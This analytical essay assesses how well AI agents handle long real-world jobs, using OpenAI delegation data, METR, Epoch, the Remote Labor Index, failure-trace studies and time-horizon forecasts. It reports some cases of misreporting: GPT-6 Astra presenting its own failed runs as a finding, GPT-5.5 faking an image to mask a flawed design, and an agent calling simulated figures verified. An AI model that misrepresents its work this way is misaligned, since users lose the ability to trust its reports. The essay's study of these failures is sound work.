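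Changes in what staff delegate may also distort the results. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that such changes may account for part of the rise since March. As agents improve, researchers may give them vaguer or harder jobs, which lowers the success rate and hides progress. OpenAI reports that staff were delegating more high-level and longer work. But researchers also learn what agents are good at, and delegating more of that work would raise the success rate. Between January and August, use of agents grew notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November.

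Such a change can change the average success rate a lot. If 30% of jobs were monitoring and the rest were inference code, agents with the rates in the table would succeed 41% of the time. If half the jobs were monitoring, they would succeed 52% of the time. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. OpenAI could similarly publish each month's rate for a fixed mix of work. Until it does, changes in delegation could make the real trend faster or slower than the published one, so they aren't clear evidence for or against Naam.

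Defenders of the benchmarks can also object that unaided success is a strict standard, since a researcher who answers one question from an agent and then gets a good result has still saved time. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs involved an intervention. If that was still true in October, a 35% success rate without help would correspond to a rate of at least 70% with or without help, though OpenAI has since revised its method.

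METR allows no help either, so strictness alone can't explain why the results differ. But METR writes its instructions to be complete, while requests to a human or AI colleague often leave something out. Faulty requests have an especially large effect on the 80% horizon. If one request in ten were impossible to fulfil, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, that cuts the 80% horizon to just over a third of its length. Naam's adjustment is already meant to correct for this, so defenders can't correct for it again.

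OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents useful despite the failures. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred the company's latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. In a separate survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep frontier coding agents. These choices were hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents. Their answers are still consistent with the low success rates, because an agent that fails half the time is worth using if its failures are easy to notice.

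Naam's figures are a better guide than METR's chart for a company deciding what to delegate without supervision, because they describe actual requests from staff. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Much of the 33-fold gap between the two probably reflects differences in human completion times and imperfect requests, but no published correction accounts for all of it.

### Jobs graded to a professional standard

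Tests on real jobs avoid some of these uncertainties, since the tester knows exactly what the agent received and what a good result looks like. Epoch AI built one from its own work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For each task, staff wrote a rubric listing what they would expect from an employee.

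*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. An agent can meet most of the items and still fail the task because one bad mistake may spoil the whole. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples to copy, while a human designer made a simple one.

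In Hong's November test, six models fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores. This is direct evidence that a model can lead on a broad range of benchmarks and still be unable to do ordinary office work unaided.

Epoch's results understate progress in one way. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once agents master it will keep showing that agents can't do the remaining tasks, so its record of removed tasks is as informative as its scores.

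The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs collected 240 paid freelance projects, worth $600 each on average, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with those of the professional who did the job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

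In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% of its graded freelance projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Claude Opus 4.8 was next at 8.3%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. About eight months earlier, the best rate was 2.5%. The evaluators had graded only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model, but even if it had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6%. Agents have improved quickly but are still far from replacing freelancers across these fields. Having a second freelancer do the same projects would make the 16.1% easier to interpret, because they wouldn't match the first on every project either.

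The same project tested whether AI judges could replace the human evaluators. The AI judges ranked the models correctly, but their scores were almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Opus 4.8. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D model in professional software and inspect it, and agents are bad at using such software.

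OpenAI's internal rates also rely on an AI classifier. The company counts only jobs whose outcome it can establish, which should make classification easier than judging a building design. But TechRadar, citing the same OpenAI study, reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If the classifier missed many of these, the true rates are below 46% and 35%, and the true gap is larger than Naam's.

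Missed details are a particular problem in AA-Briefcase, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 91 tasks set in multi-week office projects, with thousands of source files such as emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or returned unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several sources.

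Scoring by whole tasks makes any agent look worse than scoring by criteria. An agent that met each of ten independent criteria 65% of the time would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, and a manager may forgive a minor omission, so 3% probably understates how much of the work was usable. For unsupervised work, though, the share of tasks with nothing important wrong is much more useful to an employer than the share of criteria met.

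Models also score low in the specialised fields where AI companies hope to earn the most. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in 11 domains, including chip design, finance, law and biology, and the best model scored 12%. The researchers chose domains where they expect powerful models to be most profitable and aimed for frontier difficulty, so this score is weak evidence of how well models would do routine work in the same professions.

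### Research judgment

Rubrics work when people know in advance what a good result contains, but in much of research they don't. Models did poorly on the judgment tasks in the November 2026 tests by Kinniment and colleagues. METR's staff found none of the models' proposed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America nevertheless describes some improvement. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If both findings are right, the bar must be lower than usefulness. The ratings are much coarser than a time horizon, so they can show that models improved but not how quickly. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

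OpenAI's staff likewise see judgment as a weakness in agents. They told the company that agents lack "research taste", the ability to recognise which ideas deserve attention, and that some of the agents' output needs close review before anyone builds on it. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Some of the staff who carried out GPT-6.2 Astra's initial training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Agents can therefore contribute to research decisions before they can reliably make them alone.

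### Feedback, criteria and context

Differences in feedback explain some of the gap between benchmark results and real work. On a typical software task, an agent can run its code, see an error and try again within seconds. A researcher may wait months to learn whether a research direction was good, so an agent doing this work gets few chances to correct its choice, and developers get few examples to train on. Monitoring a training run, OpenAI's most successful category, provides continuous measurements.

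Clear criteria help even when feedback is slow. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples. The old versions of Bun and GitHub's Copilot runtime provided unusually complete criteria for their rewrites, which helps explain how agents could complete projects far longer than most of the jobs at OpenAI and Epoch that they fail.

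Missing context is the hardest of these causes to see from a benchmark, because test makers put everything the agent needs into the instructions to make each result fair and repeatable. Lee observes that workplace tasks are connected to other tasks and that it may be unclear what needs doing. An employee might know that a colleague abandoned a similar approach last year or that a client dislikes a certain format. AA-Briefcase suggests that putting the information somewhere in the files isn't enough, since strong models still failed to connect the scattered pieces.

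Missing context may also explain the low rate for inference code at OpenAI. Such code has to fit into a large existing system, and someone who didn't build that system may not know all its constraints. OpenAI hasn't established that this is the cause. A company could test it by giving agents the same jobs with and without a briefing from an engineer who knows the system. If the briefing made little difference, the code itself would be the problem.

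Agents can do poorly when the remaining problems are hard, even if they have fast feedback, a clear score and past solutions to study. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training takes under two minutes, and 82 improvements are already documented. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving an already highly optimised version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

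METR compared what it cost agents and people to make improvements. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain, which METR valued at about $2,500, a figure it considers very uncertain. Agents can get more improvement for the money on small budgets, but people did better above a break-even point that METR calls the expenditure horizon, which was between $0 and $3,300 for these models. Newer models may do better, but these agents fell behind even though they had fast feedback, a clear score and all the relevant history. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but many weren't very original.

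## Why agents fail on long tasks and what extends their reach

Success rates on real jobs measure how often agents fail, but they give developers little idea of what to fix. To find out, someone has to read the record of a failed run, which may contain hundreds of commands, results and remarks by the model. The mistake that caused the failure often comes long before the run visibly breaks down, so the reader has to check the earlier steps too.

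### Finding the mistake behind a failure

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They typically placed the error that decided the outcome at step 7, the point after which the agent never recovered around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble around step 16. The median run lasted 27 steps.

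In one of these runs, GPT-5 tried at step 2 to move into the folder that held a code repository. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong folder. The mistake was discovered only at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and the system reported that there was no repository.

To diagnose such a run, an investigator can trace the visible failure back to the earliest action or belief it depends on, then check what evidence the agent had at that moment. They should then restart the run from just before the suspected mistake, correct only that mistake, and see whether the agent succeeds. Without this rerun, the diagnosis is a plausible guess. Automatic tools tend to pick a step that comes too late. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports that its diagnostic tool found the right step 19% to 26% of the time when the error was in the first fifth of the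 run, compared with 54% to 57% when it was near the middle.

Sometimes the agent isn't at fault. Wang and colleagues found that a content filter crashed 26 of 58 failed runs of one system. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's labels attributed these failures to the agents.

### Early errors and ignored evidence

Wang and colleagues also traced the origin of 95 failures in six systems, most of which use several agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. Their method favours early steps because it looks for the earliest mistake that contributed to the failure. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had already labelled, the origin came before the step they had marked as decisive. Often the plan already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent only acted on it at the marked step.

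In 42% of the runs, the agent made a wrong decision despite having enough information. In another 26%, it stated a fact or reported a check without any basis. Zhao and colleagues likewise attribute 58% of decisive errors to misused information and 33% to a lack of knowledge or skill. The most common single cause, at 31%, was an assumption the agent never verified.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the agent's mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, the agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent, asked to verify the distances to some gyms, noted that the figures were "simulated" and still reported them as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the false belief, so the problem came back in another form.

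To see whether successful agents behave differently, Zhao and colleagues also examined 610 successful runs and found that 71% contained at least one error that the agent repaired. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one signal 92% of the time in the successful runs, against 37% in the failed runs before the point of no return. The models in this study date mostly from 2025, so the exact percentages have probably changed.

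Wang and colleagues judged which remedies could have detected each error and reached the part of the system it affected:

| Remedy | Failed runs within reach |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Goal, limits and success criteria fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or pages before acting | 43% |
| Rules for stopping a stalled run | 40% |
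| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. All of these figures are judgments by a language model that read the records. No human checked its annotations, and nobody reran the tasks with the remedies in place. Many of the runs were short, with a median of nine steps in the largest group. The table is useful for choosing which remedies to test, but it doesn't predict how many failures they would prevent.

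### Lost instructions, drift and early stopping

Long runs also fail in ways that short ones rarely do, partly because most harnesses summarise the context when its window fills up. *TraceLab* (2026) reports that this happened in 9.7% of the real coding sessions it covers, an average of 3.7 times per affected session. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex warns users that repeated summarising can make the model less accurate.

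*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines what the summaries leave out. In one test, agents must rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no submitting unoriginal work. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth about two. The summaries omitted these rules even though the summary prompt explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

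The same happened in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the users' requirements for the product, but 36% of their instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a forgotten feature by reading its own files, but an instruction like "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation. A test that grades only the finished program can miss this loss.

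Agents can also drift away from a goal even when it is still in their context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents had to maximise a hedge fund's profits. Most recent models kept to the goal under pressure to abandon it, but often gave it up when they were given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. A strong model may therefore fail to correct a weaker one's drift when it takes over a task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift is hard to catch because each action seems reasonable on its own.

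Agents also fail by stopping too soon. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), a test that combines many smaller goals into one task, the average share of goals completed fell from 90% to 47% as the workload grew about sixteenfold. Agents increasingly stopped with much of their tool-call allowance unused. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which simulates patient-advocacy cases, reports that 71% of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared the job finished while required work remained.

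The BABA-Bench results suggest that agents often stop early because they don't know what remains to be done, rather than because they give up too readily. When the testers supplied a verified route through each case, the success rate rose from 30% to 92% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark 1.2. In other cases, the agent simply stops to wait for another instruction. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max wrote a research hypothesis, announced that it was ready for the next instruction and quit after 65 seconds. A harness can prevent such stops by telling the agent to continue, as Salle and colleagues' harness did in one of their tests.

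### Comparing the whole with its parts

A long task gives an agent more chances to fail, so a low success rate doesn't prove that length hurts performance in any other way. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that separates the two effects. A tester divides the task into stages with clear criteria for success and lets the agent attempt each stage from a correct starting point. The tester multiplies the stages' success rates to predict how often the agent should complete the whole task, then compares this prediction with full runs by the same agent in the same harness.

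Suppose a task has ten stages and the agent passes each one 95% of the time. The predicted success rate is 0.95^10, or 60%. If about 60% of the full runs succeed, the accumulation of ordinary risk is enough to explain the failures, and the developer should work on the individual stages. If only 30% succeed, something about the full run is making the work harder. The cause might be a cluttered context, an inherited mistake or a forgotten goal. Peng and colleagues summarise the gap as a "horizon residual":

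ln(predicted rate / observed rate) = ln(0.60 / 0.30) = 0.69

A residual of zero means the prediction was right. If the residual is negative, the full runs did better than predicted, perhaps because the agent repaired early mistakes.

With 100 attempts at each stage and 50 full runs, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives this residual a 95% range of about 0.24 to 1.14, so the shortfall would be clear. The experiment could cost about $1,620. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports an average cost of $10.80 per run on its long command-line tasks. At that price, the full runs would cost $540, and 1,000 attempts at stages a tenth as long would cost about $1,080.

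The choice of starting points can distort the result. A prepared checkpoint may reveal how to divide the task, which the agent would have to work out in a full run. Peng and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable divisions and drawing a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them.

No study appears to have run the complete test, but some have run parts of it. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored roughly 80% or more on software milestones attempted separately, but the best score in continuous work on the same code was 38%. Compounding risk could explain much of that gap, since an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of five dependent milestones would have a 33% chance of completing them all. ChainSWE provides better evidence because it tests agents on the same bugs under two conditions. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the earlier repairs in the code were correct,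 but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Agents' own mistakes therefore make later work harder, at least in software.

### Summaries and written notes

The easiest way to save space in the context window is to delete material that the agent can fetch again. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that tool results made up 56% of the context in one test and tool calls another 28%. Its method drops long results but keeps a record of each call so the agent can repeat it if needed. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI have the model summarise the context by default, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026).

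Salle and colleagues tested how much summarising harms performance by forcing it at limits from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every limit. On a test of reproducing research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 at the higher limits but 0.38 at the lowest. No alternative method beat the default. Letting a small, cheap model write the summaries made no clear difference for Opus 4.6 but cut GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43.

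*Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested summarising in a separate experiment with small models and short context windows. Summarising used as many tokens overall as not summarising and took 14% more model time, because agents continued with tasks they would otherwise have abandoned when the window ran out. The cost per solved task was still 13% lower.

When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to disk, no model did clearly better. A short, organised record may be more useful. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a harness that keeps a written account of the task's state while a manager hands each piece of work to an agent with a fresh context. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.7's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.81, and its token use fell from 16.5 million to 11.1 million per task. A weaker model improved from 0.52 to 0.73 but used three times as many tokens. The comparison doesn't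 separate the effect of the notes from that of dividing the work.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme division of work so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have spoiled the result.

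Each call to the model produced just one move. The model received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often indicated confused reasoning. It collected the remaining answers until one led every other by three votes.

If the model chooses the right move with probability *p*, and all its wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer gains a lead of *k* votes first with probability

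1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

At one error per 1,000 answers, a system without voting would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would give a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and requiring a lead of three would give 99.9%. GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, solved the puzzle without an error. This reliability required at least three answers for every move, or more than three million in total.

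The method depends on features that most long tasks lack. Meyerson and colleagues knew the strategy in advance, every step had one correct answer, and a short description of the disks contained everything the next call needed. Nobody can divide the design of a new product into a million steps like these before starting, because early results determine what the later steps should be. Two programmers may write different code that works equally well, which makes it useless to count votes for identical answers. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that automatic decomposition is still an open problem and report only preliminary experiments with it.

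Voting can fail even when the steps are known. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested a similar method on a puzzle in which two rows of checkers change places. The small model o4-mini was usually right, but on a few difficult moves it was wrong more than half the time. On those moves, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If a model is right 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead reduces its chance of choosing correctly to 23%, and a ten-vote lead reduces it to 2%. The method failed with more than 11 checkers a side.

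Pushkin and Abbé partly reversed the decline by having the model plan eight moves ahead and combining plans that started from neighbouring positions. With 13 checkers a side, o4-mini then succeeded in 76% of attempts. That version needs only 195 moves, far fewer than the million in the Towers of Hanoi, so the number of steps matters less than whether the model usually gets every kind of step right.

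### Tests and checkpoints

Tests can stop an error from reaching later stages. The harness saves a copy of the work after each stage that passes and returns to that copy if the next stage fails. In the ten-stage example, if retries are independent, a perfect test and one retry per stage would raise the success rate from 60% to 97.5% with only about 5% more attempts. If the tests missed half the failures, the success rate would be 77%. The Bun and Copilot rewrites benefited from tests in this way.

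Without such tests, a developer can ask a second model to watch the run. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 runs and asked whether each run had passed the point of no return. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of the runs that had gone wrong, and it flagged fewer than 9% of them before the point of no return. It raised false alarms on only 2% to 3% of the early parts of successful runs.

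These results are much less encouraging than Wang and colleagues' estimate that a separate judge could reach 74% of failures. They made that estimate knowing the whole run and its outcome, whereas a monitor has to decide during the run. Giving the monitor a list of the task's main requirements raised its detection of neglected requirements from 3% to 22%. Summaries that drop a user's instructions could therefore also weaken the monitor, if it reads them instead of the original request.

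### Training on long tasks

Reinforcement learning can improve the model itself, but a common method stalls on the hardest tasks. It favours attempts that score above the average for a group of attempts at the same task, so when they all fail, none stands out to be favoured. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculate that when a model succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only a 34% chance of containing both a success and a failure, compared with 81% for a group of 32.

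They applied this idea to AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated everyday apps over dozens of turns. They improved a small open model by more than 50 percentage points by using larger groups of attempts and limiting how far the model could move from its starting behaviour. It reached 86.9% on the standard test and 67.6% on a harder one, even though it was rewarded only for fully correct results. Earlier researchers had left out the hardest tasks because they found them harmful to training, but Pu and colleagues found them valuable once the model made enough attempts.

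A group of 32 attempts costs about four times as much as a group of eight. At $10.80 a run, the average on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, a single group of 32 would cost about $346, and training has to revisit each task many times. Longer runs also slow training. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), doubling the length of the training runs raised training time from about 22 hours to 51. Starting with the shorter runs and then using only a selected half of the longer ones cut the total to 39 hours.

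Developers are trying other ways to make training on long tasks more efficient. *Long-MDR* (2026) starts training with short runs and extends them to 75 turns as the model improves, since long runs early in training consist largely of wasted actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) has the model retry from the step where it went wrong. This made each round of training take 2.4 times as long on a short puzzle but run 11% faster on a task of about 33 turns, because the retries skipped most of the work. *QwenGyre* (2026) explains that in very long runs, summaries and helper agents break the run into separate records, and a careless average of these can give many short side jobs more weight than the main work.

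### Which limits are giving way

Running out of context is becoming less of an obstacle in tasks whose progress is stored in files. GPT-5.4 showed no decline after 16 or more summaries in one run, while GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline after about eight. Salle and colleagues can't say whether newer models write better summaries or have had more practice at continuing from them. Either explanation suggests that ordinary model development is reducing the problem. Engineers can also get agents through known procedures with checkable steps, though this takes repeated attempts. Where a program can grade the final result, training with more computing power can make successful runs longer.

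These advances favour the kinds of software tasks that METR uses, so the time horizons it measures could keep growing quickly while progress in other work lags. Even on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, which consists of automatically graded command-line tasks, the best of 17 models passed only 28.3% of the tasks in July 2026, and the average model passed 6.4%.

There has been much less progress on two weaknesses. Agents still build on untested assumptions, and monitors seldom catch these in time. Agents also lose instructions about how to do a job. A harness can keep the original request word for word, but this only partly solves the problem because users add corrections as the work proceeds. For example, an accountant's client might mention only once that a payment is disputed, and no automatic test would reveal that the agent had forgotten it. Training offers limited help with such work while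 grading it remains expensive, and current agents don't retain what they learn from mistakes on the job.

Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how much of the ability to complete long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness. The answer affects how fast agents can improve. A developer can improve a harness within days and use it with every model, as the gains from LongHorizon-Harness illustrate, but a harness can't include a check that nobody knows how to write. Running Peng and colleagues' test on successive models in the same harness would show whether the models are getting better at long work itself or only at its individual stages.

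## Estimating when the milestone will be reached

Better models and better harnesses both lengthen the tasks an agent can finish, and the time horizon captures their combined effect. A forecaster can therefore extend the trend without knowing how much each contributes. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the current horizon and the target. Going from 16 hours to 128 takes three doublings, because 128 is 16 × 2 × 2 × 2. A month of human work is about 167 hours (a 2,000-hour working year divided by 12), which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours.

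### Dates for a month of work

METR's chart gives two starting points, both for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model's horizon was about 16 hours at 50% and about four hours at 80%. Two much lower starting points, for October 2026, come from OpenAI's record of the jobs its staff delegate. The 50% horizon of 2.2 hours follows from the company's success rates, and the 80% horizon of 16 minutes is Naam's estimate. The table shows when each horizon would reach 167 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, or every seven months, the rate in METR's first paper.

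| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50%: 16 hours | 3.4 | April 2027 | Early 2028 |
| METR's tasks, 80%: 4 hours | 5.4 | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| OpenAI's jobs, 50%: 2.2 hours | 6.2 | September 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| OpenAI's jobs, 80%: 16 minutes | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |

The claim that agents will do month-long tasks within months fits only the first row, and only at the faster rate.

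The lower two rows assume that horizons on real jobs grow as fast as horizons on METR's tests, which nobody has shown. OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October, and at that rate it would reach a month of work in mid-2029. Its 80% horizon grew so slowly that the same calculation gives a date after 2040. That date is unreliable because the 80% horizon is very sensitive to small changes in OpenAI's success rates.

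The formula can also be used to check two of the forecasts for June 2027, including the accountancy forecast, which requires 80% success on eight-hour tasks. Accounting may be easier or harder for agents than AI research, but if their horizon starts at 16 minutes, it must double 4.9 times to reach eight hours, which would happen in April 2028 at the faster rate. Reaching eight hours by June 2027 would require the horizon to double every seven or eight weeks.

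The forecast of 95% success on METR's eight-hour tasks is more likely to come true. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. On METR's curve, a model with that ratio needs a 50% horizon of 152 hours to pass 95% of eight-hour tasks. The faster trend reaches 152 hours around the end of March 2027, and the slower one reaches it in early 2028. Both dates depend on the curve holding at high success rates, where METR has little data.

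### Which input matters most

A percentage error in the doubling time causes the same percentage error in the wait. Using seven months instead of 3.6 adds almost a year in the first row of the table and more than two and a half years in the last. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses values closer to 3.6 months. Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland lowered his to 4.5. The date in the first row would be May 2027 with Kokotajlo's estimate and July 2027 with Lifland's.

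An error in the starting horizon usually matters less. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the milestone arrives one doubling time later, however distant the target. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in METR's human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower. Sampling error can move the date further. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate.

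The definition of the milestone can affect the estimated date as much as the doubling time does. On Mythos Preview's figures, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds two doublings. Replacing METR's tasks with OpenAI's jobs, still at 80%, adds another 3.9. Two people who agree about the trend can therefore give dates more than two years apart if one means 50% success on tidy test tasks and the other means dependable work in a company. Extending the target from a month to a year adds 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate.

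### Inferring horizons from the ECI

METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its January tasks, so forecasters often infer the horizons of newer models from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Naam's rule of five ECI points per doubling of the 80% horizon can be written as

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(ECI gain ÷ 5)

By this rule, a model ten points above Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of 16 hours. Naam infers a horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI's models, which corresponds to a lead of about six points over Mythos Preview. Naam also relays an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours. Using Anthropic's internal version of the index, Todd put the horizon of the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours, presumably at 50% success.

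Starting from nine hours in October 2026, the 80% horizon would reach a month of work in January 2028 at the faster rate and in spring 2029 at the slower rate. The two dates are closer together than in the table because the inferred horizon took about five months to double after April, a pace between the two rates. The comparison is rough because it sets OpenAI's models against one of Anthropic's.

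The rule also applies a pattern to models other than those it was drawn from. In February 2026, a forecaster using a similar method fitted METR's horizons for eight models to an enlarged version of the index, and the fit put Claude Opus 4.6 far ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex. Google then published benchmark scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks, and the same method put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead. The forecaster had guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6, after allowing for companies' tendency to publish their best scores, but METR's corrected figure was 12 hours.

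### Reasons to expect faster growth

METR extrapolates with an exponential curve because, in its 2025 analysis, that curve fitted the horizons of models since 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because it has seen no slowing. But it notes that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence against a later plateau.

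If AI speeds up AI research, successive doublings should get shorter. Suppose the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *N* doublings is then

3.6 × (1 − 0.9^*N*) / 0.1

For the 3.4 doublings in the first row of the table, this gives about 11 months instead of 12. For the 9.3 doublings in the last row, it gives 22 months instead of 33, which moves the date from mid-2029 to about September 2028. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, the dates would be May 2027 and January 2031. The shape of the trend hardly affects the date for a target three doublings away but greatly affects it for one nine doublings away. The accelerating curve also passes every horizon, however long, within 36 months, which is a reason not to extend it very far.

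Forecasters can easily count the same speed-up twice. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has sped up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. The 3.6-month doubling time already includes part of that speed-up, because agents helped build some of the models behind it. Dividing 3.6 months by 1.7, which gives about two months, would count that part again.

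Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, gives another reason to expect faster growth. She argues that very long tasks may add few new difficulties. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces that different people can do. So agents that consistently manage 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some planning and others carrying out the pieces. The horizon would then rise very quickly. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern in shorter tasks, where models had little extra trouble going from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute ones.

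Cotra doubts that this will work completely. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Also, a project that agents can finish through written handoffs is closer to a set of shorter tasks, so a rapidly rising time horizon might not mean that agents had become much better at work whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

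Some of the rapid growth since 2024 may have come from companies shifting a larger share of their training computing power to reinforcement learning, which is a one-time gain. If reinforcement learning used 1% of a company's training computing power, the company could expand it a hundredfold by taking power from other uses. After that, the computing power for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as the company's total for training. In early 2026, one forecaster expected this limit to return the doubling time to about seven months during 2026 or 2027. The same forecaster estimated that continuing to expand the total after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, which limits that growth too.

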